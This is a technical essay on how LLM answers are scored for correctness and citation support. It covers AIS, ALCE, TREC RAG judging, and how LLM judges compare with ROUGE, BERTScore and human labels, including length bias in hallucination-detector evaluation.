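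Correctness and support can come apart in both directions. Suppose again that Maya moved in March 2021 and that the assistant cites one of the user's messages:

| | The cited message supports the reply | The cited message doesn't support the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | "March 2021", citing a message from 3 March 2021 that reads "Maya moved to Lisbon today" | "March 2021", citing a message that mentions the move but no date |
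| Wrong | "June 2019", citing an old message with that date, which the user later corrected | "June 2019", citing a message that mentions the move but no date |

A comparison with the gold answer separates the rows but not the columns.

Gold answers can be unsupported by their source. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) describes one that dates the musical *Carousel* to 1945. The year is right, but the passage supplied with the question is about Liverpool football club and mentions the musical without dating it. The researchers had annotators check 200 gold answers from each of four datasets. Among the answers the annotators could interpret, the source supported 91.0% in ToTTo (descriptions of tables), 87.8% in QReCC (conversational questions), 54.1% in CNN/DM (news summaries) and 15.6% in Wizard of Wikipedia (informative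 chat). The writers of the Wizard of Wikipedia replies were free to add their own opinions. One model trained to stick to its source reached 92.4% on the same dataset, and a metric based on similarity to the gold answers could well give it a lower score for that.

### The "according to" test

In Rashkin and colleagues' framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a sentence s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would agree with "According to P, s". The reader first has to work out what the sentence means in context. For example, "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A paragraph that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports this sentence, although the reader has to calculate his age from them.

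Annotators apply the test in two stages. They first read the response without the source and decide whether they can understand it. If they can, they see the source and decide whether it supports all the information in the response. A single unsupported detail makes the response fail. Hiding the source at first stops annotators from using it to fill gaps in a vague response. Five people judge each response, and the majority decides.

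AIS is designed to leave truth and relevance to other measures. For example, a user asked which era the British Invasion in music took place in, and a model listed the leading bands instead. Annotators rated the reply attributable because the source named the same bands, but a correctness judge should reject it because it doesn't answer the question.

As a sanity check, Rashkin and colleagues compared two versions of a small T5 model on QReCC. Annotators found 87.9% of the interpretable answers attributable when the model could read the source document, and 25.2% when it couldn't. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 92% of attribution judgements, depending on the dataset. In samples of 50 examples per dataset, individual annotators agreed less often with a consensus of two experts, on 78% of judgements for QReCC and 86% for CNN/DM. Most of the QReCC disagreements were about names, such as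 whether a passage about "mayer" supports a claim about John Mayer.

Even after practice, annotators took an average of 73 seconds to judge each conversational answer and 264 seconds to judge each summary, which is a strong reason to automate the test.

### Citation precision and recall

Automatic scoring usually follows four steps:

1. Split the response into claims. Many scorers simply treat each sentence as one claim.
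2. Pair each claim with the passages it cites.
3. Label the support for each pair as full, partial or none.
4. Calculate citation precision, which falls when citations don't support their claims, and citation recall, which falls when claims lack support.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, give full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. If each claim has at most one citation, then:

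citation precision = sum of weights / number of citations

citation recall = sum of weights / number of claims

Suppose the assistant makes three claims about Maya:

| Claim | Cited message | Support | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maya moved to Lisbon in March 2021 | April 2021: "Maya landed in Lisbon last month" | full | 1 |
| She had just left her job at a bank | March 2021: "Maya finally quit her job" | partial, because the message doesn't mention a bank | 0.5 |
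| She grew up in Sweden | none | none | 0 |

Citation precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and citation recall is 1.5/3 = 0.50. The judge needs the date of the first message to interpret "last month". The claim about Sweden lowers recall even if it is true and another message would have supported it.

Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. If the assistant drops its citation for the job, precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 0.33, although the text of the answer hasn't changed.

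### ALCE and automatic citation scores

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first benchmark to score citations automatically. It uses 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, including ELI5. ALCE judges whether citations support the claims with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is trained to decide whether one text entails another, rather than with a prompted chat model. The NLI model outputs only yes or no, so partial support counts as none.

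A sentence has a citation recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and all its cited passages together entail it. Otherwise its recall is 0. A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. ALCE calls a citation irrelevant when two conditions hold:

- The cited passage doesn't entail the sentence on its own.
- The other cited passages still entail the sentence without it.

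Two passages both count as relevant if each supplies half of the evidence for a sentence. They also both count if each supports the whole sentence, because Gao and colleagues didn't want to penalise writers for citing extra sources on important claims.

The three standards give the Maya reply very different results:

| Standard | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted support, as in the TREC track | 0.75 | 0.50 |
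| ALCE, full support only | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| AIS, whole reply | not attributable | not attributable |

ALCE's rule can still reject a useful citation. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence that makes two claims and cites two passages. The first passage supports both claims and the second supports only one, so ALCE marks the second citation as redundant, even though it is a reasonable source for the claim it supports. Splitting the sentence into its two claims fixes this.

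Splitting an answer into separate claims can hide errors. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries because two sentences can each be faithful to the source and still mislead together, for example when a summary puts events in the wrong order. A scorer that checks claims one by one should also check any cause, comparison or sequence that connects them.

To validate ALCE, Gao and colleagues compared its labels with human ones. The labels matched on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. Agreement was lower on precision partly because people could label a citation as partial support, while the NLI model had no such label.

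Correctness and attribution can diverge widely on the same benchmark. The researchers tested ChatGPT with five retrieved passages and then without any, using a program in the second case to add the best-matching citations afterwards. On ELI5, the version without passages scored higher on correctness (18.6 versus 12.0) but much lower on citation recall (15.5 versus 51.1). Its answers were often right but didn't resemble any passage closely enough for the program to find a good citation. The low recall means that a reader couldn't check the answers with the citations provided, though the answers could still be true and have sources elsewhere.

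Selecting answers by an automatic citation score also inflates that score. Gao and colleagues generated four answers per question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On the ASQA dataset, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 points, from 75.3 to 83.9, but human-rated recall by only 4.6 points, from 74.7 to 79.3. The citations improved, but only about half as much as the increase in the automatic score implied.

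### Human and LLM support labels at TREC

The most direct test of an LLM judge on citations comes from the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track of TREC, an evaluation series run by the US standards institute NIST. Systems answered broad questions from Bing search logs and cited web passages sentence by sentence. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments of the citations with those of NIST's human judges on 45 submissions and 36 questions.

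GPT-4o received one sentence and one cited passage at a time. Its prompt included the "according to" test and a warning that fluent text can contain slight inaccuracies. It returned one of the three support labels without an explanation.

For 22 questions, the human judges produced 6,742 labels without seeing GPT-4o's. They chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. Given how often each side used each label, chance would produce about 34% agreement. For the other 14 questions, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement was 72%. I would not read the higher figure as evidence that GPT-4o judged those questions better, since people tend to accept a suggested label when a case is unclear.

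GPT-4o was also more lenient:

| Label, judges working from scratch | Human | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |
| Average support weight | 0.53 | 0.64 |

The human judges found no support about twice as often as GPT-4o did. If their labels are right, GPT-4o scores a system's citations about 11 points too high.

The human judges' labels may be wrong, however. One answer described Taylor Swift as becoming "less naive" as she matured, and the cited passage included the quote "now she's way less naive". The human judge chose no support and GPT-4o chose partial support, which seems closer. To investigate such disagreements, Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 pairs. This person agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa of 0.27) than with the original human judges (0.07). Both values are low and depend on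 one person's reading, but they suggest that some of the 44% disagreement came from human error.

The judge was more dependable for ranking systems. Kendall's tau between the human and GPT-4o rankings was above 0.79, so the two agreed on the order of roughly nine in ten pairs of systems. GPT-4o's labels could therefore be useful for comparing systems even if a single "full support" label is weak evidence that a citation is good.

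Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but to save money, Thakur and colleagues judged only the first. A sentence whose evidence was spread over two passages could therefore be rated partially supported at best, and useless citations after the first did not lower the score.

### Responses that make no claims

"I don't know" contains no factual claims and cites nothing, so its citation precision is 0/0. If recall counts only factual claims, recall is also 0/0. A program that counts 0/0 as 1 gives a perfect attribution score to a model that refuses every question.

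ALCE and the TREC track avoid this by treating every sentence as needing a citation and giving no recall credit to a sentence without one. But a justified "I don't know" then gets the same recall credit as an uncited, invented date, which is none.

A longer refusal, such as "There is no mention of when Maya moved to Lisbon", is a claim about all of the user's messages, so no single cited message can support it. To check it, a judge would have to read every message or use a benchmark label that marks the question as unanswerable.

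A response can also make well-supported claims that are useless. Gao and colleagues returned the top retrieved passage as the answer, with a citation to itself, and got almost perfect citation scores. ALCE's separate fluency measure penalizes this response because the copied passage is much longer than a human answer. Returning only the passage's first two sentences avoids that penalty but scores poorly on correctness.

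FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in 2024, gives a model a document and a request that calls for a long response. LLM judges first decide whether the response adequately addresses the request. If it doesn't, they disqualify it, so an evasive or vague answer fails even if the document supports every sentence in it. They then check whether the document supports the responses that remain.

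RAGAS, a popular software library for testing systems that retrieve documents, scores faithfulness and answer relevancy separately. Faithfulness is the share of claims in the answer that the retrieved text supports. For answer relevancy, a language model writes questions that the answer would fit, and RAGAS measures how similar they are to the user's question. The language model also flags non-committal answers such as "I don't know", which get a relevancy of 0. This penalises evasion, but it also penalises a correct refusal when the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer. Averages of RAGAS relevancy should therefore exclude unanswerable questions.

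### Correct but ungrounded answers

Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DyadMem*, judge correctness first and check support only for correct answers. Their benchmark has 61,210 questions about synthetic conversations between users and assistants, and every question has an answer. Each of 20 models builds its own store of memories from the conversations, retrieves up to 16 memories per question and answers from those. GPT-5-mini compares each answer with the gold answer and, if the answer is correct, decides whether the retrieved memories entail it.

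Between 4.0% and 27.4% of the models' correct answers were ungrounded. Requiring support changes which models look better:

| Model | Correct | Refused | Ungrounded, share of correct answers | Correct and grounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K3 | 74.9% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.6% | 15.9% | 25.0% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 54.9% | 24.9% | 6.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6% | 16.2% | 27.4% | 31.7% |
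| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.4% | 42.1% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.1% | 43.1% | 10.3% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.6% | 59.9% | 23.8% | 17.3% |

Tao and colleagues highlight a reversal between the two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3-4B leads by 5.5 points on correctness because it answers far more questions, but Qwen3.5-9B leads by 2.5 points when answers must also be supported. The reversal between GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is larger, with a 6.8-point lead for one model becoming a 4.8-point lead for the other.

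Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest ungrounded rate but refuses 42.1% of the questions, all of which are answerable. Qwen3-30B-A3B refuses even more, yet nearly a quarter of its correct answers are unsupported, so frequent refusals don't guarantee good grounding. The share of all questions with a correct and grounded answer is the best single figure here, because refusals and unsupported answers both lower it.

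Checking attribution only for correct answers saves judge calls but merges the two wrong-answer cells of the two-by-two table. If a model stores a false memory and answers from it faithfully, DyadMem records an ordinary error, the same as if the model had made the answer up. A developer would want to tell these apart, since a false memory points to a fault in how the system stores information. The ungrounded rates also depend on the judge's decisions about whether answers are supported, which nobody compared with human decisions. Human annotators labelled 5,935 answers for correctness only, and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 86.5% of them.

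### Rankings under overlap metrics, a judge and people

In *FindLink*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) scored the same systems with overlap metrics, an LLM judge and human raters. Their benchmark consists of questions about gastrointestinal cancer research. For each question, every system gets the same evidence and has to determine what that evidence supports. The researchers calculated ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore on all 1,545 test questions, and had the judge score answers to 120 of them from 0 to 5. Three people rated answers to 24 questions.

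The judge and the human raters used the same five criteria: answer quality, support from the evidence, citation correctness, citation completeness, and whether the answer stays within the limits of the studies. Under the judge's prompt, a valid source identifier doesn't prove support, and an invalid citation for a central claim should normally cap the score at 2.

The table shows how selected systems rank among the 12 for which Wei and colleagues published human scores. I calculated the rank correlations in the last row over all 12 systems. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order as the human raters gave.

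| System | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | Judge, 120 questions | Judge, 24 questions | Humans, 24 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FindLink | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8= | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8= | 8 |
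| Correlation with humans | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.93 | |

ROUGE-L badly underrates Claude Sonnet 4.6, which people ranked second. BERTScore overrates Gemini 3.5 Flash, ranking it second when people ranked it eighth. The judge gets both about right on the 24 questions that people rated, but it underrates Hunyuan-7B, giving it 2.25 when people gave it 3.48.

The judge's correlation of 0.93 is not directly comparable with the overlap metrics' correlations, because the judge and the human raters scored the same 24 questions. On the judge's 120 questions, its correlation with the human ranking drops to 0.82, about the same as METEOR's. All of these correlations are also easy to inflate, because there are only 12 systems and several are very weak. The individual reversals are better evidence against the overlap metrics than the correlations are.

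Wei and colleagues don't report citation correctness separately. The judge gives only one overall score, so its agreement with people could come mostly from answer quality. It could miss many bad citations and still rank the systems well if systems with better answers also tend to cite better.

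## How far the scores agree with people, and what changes when they are replaced

The human ratings in *FindLink* cover only 24 questions. Larger studies have compared automatic scorers with human labels of "correct" or "incorrect" on hundreds or thousands of answers. Recent LLM judges agree with people far more often than token F1 or ROUGE does. Plain substring matching compares better with the judges than those two metrics do. Almost none of this evidence covers abstentions.

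### The first comparisons, in 2023

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches with short gold answers. Two of the researchers marked each answer correct or incorrect without knowing which system wrote it. They could use a search engine, so they judged whether the answer was true rather than whether it matched the gold answer. A third person settled the 202 answers they disagreed on.

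The table shows the accuracy of four systems, in percent, under each way of scoring:

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | LLM judge | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6 | 27.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| EMDR², a retrieval system | 53.2 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| DPR, an older retrieval system | 45.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 58.8 |

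Without examples to imitate, InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, tended to write long statements and came last of the 12 systems on exact match, by 21 points. People ranked it joint fourth, and the judge, which was also InstructGPT, ranked it first. Across all 12 systems, Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.75 for the judge, 0.37 for token F1 and 0.23 for exact match.

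The judge overrated the long answers because it missed invented details. People rejected 86 of the answers that InstructGPT wrote without examples in its prompt, and 47 of those contained claims that no source supported. The judge accepted 30 of the 47, while GPT-4, judging with the same prompt, accepted 9.

GPT-4 improved much less on the opposite error, rejecting answers that people accept. People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. The InstructGPT judge still rejected 149 of them, and GPT-4 rejected 137. Some of the 493 were hard to judge correctly, because in 14% of them the question was ambiguous or the gold answer was wrong. For example, the dataset gave "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, so a judge that relies on the gold answer will reject the true one, "Mestizos".

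Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, labelled a much larger set of answers, from five systems responding to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. For "lexical matching", they used exact match for the one retrieval system and substring match for the four chat models, so the metric did not penalize long answers the way token F1 does. On Natural Questions, it rejected a correct answer in 14.7% of all cases and accepted a wrong one in 1.1%.

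Their published proportions give each scorer's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects:

| Scorer, Natural Questions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical matching | 80% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 judge | 80% | 88% |
| BERTScore, pass mark 0.5 | 80% | 48% |

In 2023, a substring match did slightly better than an LLM judge. The judge was weakest on Bing Chat's answers, which were long and full of extra information. It agreed with people on only 69.5% of them, compared with 93.6% of the retrieval system's short answers, and it accepted just 64.8% of the Bing Chat answers that people considered correct. Asking the judge to reason step by step raised its agreement on Bing Chat to 80.4%, but asking it to give reasons for its verdict lowered agreement to 55.6%.

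Kamalloo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used text-davinci-003 as their judge, but one study highlights long wrong answers that it accepted, and the other highlights long correct answers that it rejected. The studies used different prompts and different human standards. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to judge only the direct answer and ignore any explanation after it, so an invented detail in the explanation did not count as an error. A judge's length bias can evidently favor or penalize long answers, and the direction found in one study may not hold for another prompt.

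Wang and colleagues also conclude that no scorer ranked the five systems as people did, but in their own TriviaQA results, lexical matching produced the same order as the human scores. For Natural Questions, two of their tables give different human scores (ChatGPT-3.5 gets 73.0% in one and 63.0% in the other), so I would not rely on any ranking comparison there.

### Expert preferences between long answers

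Substring matching is no help with paragraph-length answers, because they have no short gold string to find. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in seven fields, such as biology, economics and law, to choose the better of two long answers to questions from Reddit. The experts made 260 judgments on 140 pairs. The researchers then counted how often each automatic metric preferred the same answer as the expert:

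| Method | Agreement with experts |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 50% |
| BERTScore | 57% |
| ROUGE | 58% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 68% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on human preferences | 69% |
| Another expert | 80% |

The figures for ROUGE and BERTScore come from 109 pairs, so their margin of error is about nine points, and neither metric is clearly better than chance. Choosing the longer answer did better than both, but it is also unreliable. It matched people's choice only 48% of the time on pairs of model answers from the study by Krishna and colleagues.

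The experts' preferences depend on more than correctness. Xu and colleagues analysed 50 of their written justifications and found that the experts mentioned factual accuracy most often, but ease of understanding most often decided their choice. The study is evidence against using overlap metrics for long answers, but it did not include a prompted LLM judge, so it doesn't show whether one would do better.

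### Newer judges on short answers

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang et al., 2025) compared automatic scores with human labels for 1,288 answers from eight models to 161 questions, drawn from four reading-comprehension datasets. One annotator labelled each answer. Among the LLM judges, the correlation with these labels was 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.65 for the much smaller Mistral 7B. The correlation was 0.40 for token F1 with a pass mark of 0.5, and 0.22 for exact match. Lowering the pass mark to 0.3 raised F1's correlation only to 0.45.

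The sample may have been biased against the overlap metrics. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in it exactly matched a gold answer, although the model scored 61.0% on exact match over the larger set of questions from one of the four datasets. A random sample would almost certainly have included some exact matches, so this one probably overrepresented cases where exact match fails. That would lower the correlations for exact match and F1.

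The best judge's correlation with people was 0.90 on numbers but only 0.35 on occupations, a group of 72 answers. When the gold answer was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", the judge accepted "hip hop artist" but the annotator did not. When the gold answer was "actor", the judge accepted a list of five occupations that included it. The judge's only instruction was to check whether the answer matched the gold answer or was a valid alternative. A rubric that specifies how to treat missing and extra items would settle both cases.

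The Qwen judge's correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.91 when it was not given the source passage. Ho and colleagues suggest that comparing two short answers is simple enough that the passage is mostly a distraction.

The most careful human comparison is from Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer 450 questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA in one brief but complete sentence, and had four people label every answer. The table shows the range of Cohen's kappa between each scorer and the four annotators:

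| Scorer | Pass mark | Kappa with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L, F version | 0.5 | 0 |
| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| Token F1 | 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L, F version | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L, F version | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L, recall version | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 72B as a judge | none | 0.80–0.85 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Another annotator | none | 0.83–0.86 |

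The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. ROUGE-L with a pass mark of 0.5, a common choice in this field, had a kappa of 0 because it gave nearly every answer the same label. This happened because a full sentence rarely scores 0.5 against a gold answer of a few words. BERTScore also agreed poorly with people, even though the researchers had picked the pass mark that gave it the best agreement.

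The recall version of ROUGE-L ignores extra words, and switching to it raised kappa from about 0.2 to above 0.7, so length was the main problem with ROUGE on these answers. Recall still falls short of the judge, partly because it rejects paraphrases and can wrongly accept answers that list several options.

AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts are consistent, matched a prompted judge with 72 billion parameters. It could be a good option when a large judge is too expensive, at least for short factual answers like these.

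### A sample chosen for disagreement

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines whether ROUGE is reliable enough for evaluating hallucination detectors, programs that try to flag a model's wrong answers without knowing the gold answer. Researchers usually test these detectors on answers labelled right or wrong using ROUGE. The paper compares ROUGE-L (F-measure, with a pass mark of 0.3) with a GPT-4o mini judge.

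Three people labelled each of 200 answers that Mistral 7B had given to NQ-Open questions. They followed guidelines from *Judging the Judges*, an earlier study of how well LLM judges match people. Precision in this table is the share of flagged answers that people also considered wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the scorer flagged:

| | LLM judge | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- |
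| Precision | 0.736 | 0.401 |
| Recall | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Agreement with people | 0.723 | 0.142 |

The agreement figures are almost certainly Cohen's kappa, not percentages. If people rejected 70 of the 200 answers, the following counts reproduce every number in the table. The judge flagged 91 answers, 24 of them wrongly, and ROUGE flagged 167, 100 of them wrongly. Each missed three of the answers that people rejected. By these counts, the judge agreed with people on 86.5% of the answers and ROUGE on 48.5%.

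This table shows that ROUGE has low precision and high recall, so it flags nearly all the wrong answers but also most of the correct ones. The paper's abstract reports the same pattern, but its discussion of the table says the opposite, that ROUGE has high precision and misses many hallucinations.

The length ceiling explains most of these rejections. With a one-word gold answer and a pass mark of 0.3, any reply of six or more words fails. Wrong answers can still pass. In the paper's example, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the gold answer "24 episodes".

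The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed. This is a sensible way to study ROUGE's errors, but it makes the gap in accuracy between the two look larger than it would be on everyday answers. With yes-or-no labels, exactly one scorer is right when they disagree, and both are right or both are wrong when they agree, so only the disagreements contribute to the gap.

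The judge matched people on 86.5% of the 200 answers and ROUGE on 48.5%, so the two scorers must have disagreed with each other on between 76 and 130 answers. They can't have disagreed on all 200, because their rates of matching people would then add up to 100%, not 135%. If they disagreed on 100, the judge was right on 88 of those and ROUGE on 12, which produces the 38-point gap. If they had disagreed on only 20% of answers, the same success rates on those disagreements would produce a gap of 15 points.

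How often the judge and ROUGE disagree depends on the model and the prompt. When Mistral answered NQ-Open questions without examples in its prompt, the judge accepted 39.0% of its answers and ROUGE accepted 7.8%, so they disagreed on at least 31%. When Llama 3.1 8B had five examples of short answers in its prompt, the judge accepted 29.2% and ROUGE 28.1%. These two accuracy figures are nearly equal, though disagreements on individual answers may cancel out in the totals.

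ROUGE also agrees better with the judge when there is no fixed pass mark. Across three datasets, with no examples in the prompt, an answer the judge accepted had a higher ROUGE score than one it rejected about 88% of the time for Llama and 83% for Mistral. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from turning the score into a pass-or-fail label at 0.3.

### What happened to the detectors

A detector gives each answer a suspicion score, often based on how uncertain the model was when it wrote the answer. The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC depends on which answers count as wrong, so changing the scorer can change a detector's result even when the detector stays the same.

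*The Illusion of Progress* tests six detectors on the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The largest changes were for Mistral on NQ-Open, with no examples in the prompt:

| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
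| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. eRank, Eigenscore and LogDet use the model's internal activations. The first row is a baseline that rates longer answers as more likely to be wrong, and with ROUGE labels it beat all six detectors.

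The paper reports Perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584 as a 45.9% drop, which comes from dividing the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual, gives 31%. Since guessing already scores 0.5, a better description is that the detector's advantage over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters. Replacing ROUGE labels with judge labels also changes the ranking, moving semantic entropy from fifth to first.

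Most results changed less than this, and some improved. For Llama, Perplexity's average AUROC over the three datasets rose from 0.715 with ROUGE labels to 0.725 with judge labels. Putting five examples in the prompt usually narrowed the gap, probably because the models then answered in short phrases like the gold answers.

Length remained a useful signal with judge labels. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, just below semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama, the best length measure reached 0.751, compared with 0.784 for Perplexity, the best detector. The paper suggests that models elaborate more when they are wrong. Part of the effect could come from the judge if it tends to reject long correct answers, as the GPT-3.5 judge did with Bing Chat's answers.

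A repetition test isolates length from content. The researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no facts, and calculated AUROC again:

| Dataset | Original | Repeated once | Twice | Four times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

Detection appears to improve on all three datasets, although the correctness of the answers did not change. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match Perplexity's scores with ROUGE labels, but the SQuAD value does not (Perplexity scored 0.516 there), so it is unclear whether all three rows describe the same detector.

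### How a shared length bias inflates results

A noisy scorer would normally make detectors look worse. Santilli and colleagues prove this for errors that are unrelated to the detector's suspicion scores. Let A be the detector's true AUROC, a the share of accepted answers that are really correct, and b the share of rejected answers that are really wrong. Their result simplifies to:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (A − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

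With a perfect scorer, a and b are both 1 and the measured value is correct. Otherwise, the measured value moves towards 0.5 by the same factor for every detector, so the detectors keep their order as long as a + b is greater than 1, apart from chance variation.

The counts for ROUGE on the 200 Mistral answers give a = 30/33 = 0.91 and b = 67/167 = 0.40, so the factor a + b − 1 is 0.31. If ROUGE's errors were random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have an AUROC of 0.59. But Perplexity scored much higher with ROUGE labels than with the more accurate judge's labels. Random errors can't explain that, so ROUGE's errors must be related to the detector's scores.

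The proof also covers this second case. If a scorer tends to reject correct answers that the detector finds suspicious, the measured AUROC is too high. Answer length can cause this. Suppose four replies to the question about where Maya grew up have the gold answer "Sweden", and the detector treats longer replies as more suspicious:

| Reply | Words | Really correct? | ROUGE-L | Label with pass mark 0.3 |
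| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In Sweden | 2 | yes | 0.67 | correct |
| Probably in Norway | 3 | no | 0 | wrong |
| Maya grew up in Norway before she moved to Lisbon | 10 | no | 0 | wrong |
| Maya grew up in Sweden before she moved to Lisbon for work | 12 | yes | 0.15 | wrong |

The wrong reply is longer in two of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong reply, so the detector's true AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. ROUGE labels the 12-word reply wrong, which leaves "In Sweden" as the only one labeled correct. All three replies labeled wrong are longer than it, so the measured AUROC is 1.

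Some real detectors depend on length almost as directly. Negative sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer and treats a low product as a sign of uncertainty. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a 2-word answer has a probability of 0.81 and a 12-word answer has 0.28. The longer answer is scored as much less certain, although its individual words are just as probable.

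Santilli and colleagues tested how much this matters with 7 correctness functions (their term for scorers), 4 datasets, 4 models and 8 uncertainty methods. They used rank correlations to measure how strongly each scorer and method was related to answer length:

| Scorer or method | Strength of correlation with length, ignoring the sign |
| --- | --- |
| BERTScore | 0.7 |
| Token F1, pass mark 0.3 | 0.6 |
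| ROUGE-L, F version, pass mark 0.3 | 0.6 |
| AlignScore | 0.1 |
| ROUGE-L, recall version | 0.0 |
| LLM judge | 0.0 |
| Negative sequence probability | 0.9 |
| Probe trained on ROUGE labels | 0.7 |
| Probe trained on judge labels | 0.0 |

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. The two probes differed only in their training labels, and the predictions of the one trained on ROUGE labels became strongly related to answer length. Overlap metrics can therefore distort a detector's training as well as its evaluation.

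The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the scorer. Length alone was competitive when the labels came from an overlap or embedding metric, but it ranked last when they came from AlignScore or the judge. AlignScore, the judge and ROUGE-L recall also produced more stable rankings than the other scorers.

Length's last-place ranking seems to conflict with *The Illusion of Progress*, where length was still useful with judge labels. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for one complete sentence, which limits how much length can vary. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for answers as brief as possible, and a model may follow that instruction more closely when it can answer correctly.

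Replacing ROUGE with a judge removes most of the length bias, but a judge and a detector can share other biases. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same language model for both could correlate their errors and inflate the detector's score. Writing style might have a similar effect when a detector relies on how confident an answer sounds. Although their judge did well, Santilli and colleagues recommend comparing a judge with human labels before using it on a new task.

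### What these studies say about abstentions

All of these results concern correctness. The studies used questions with gold answers and mostly gave annotators two labels, so a refusal could only count as wrong. In one example from Ho and colleagues, a model replied that the text did not mention where an Egyptian prince's mother was buried. The gold answer was the tomb "QV66", and both the annotator and the judge marked the reply incorrect. That is reasonable when the model should have answered, but it doesn't show whether the judge could recognise a justified refusal.

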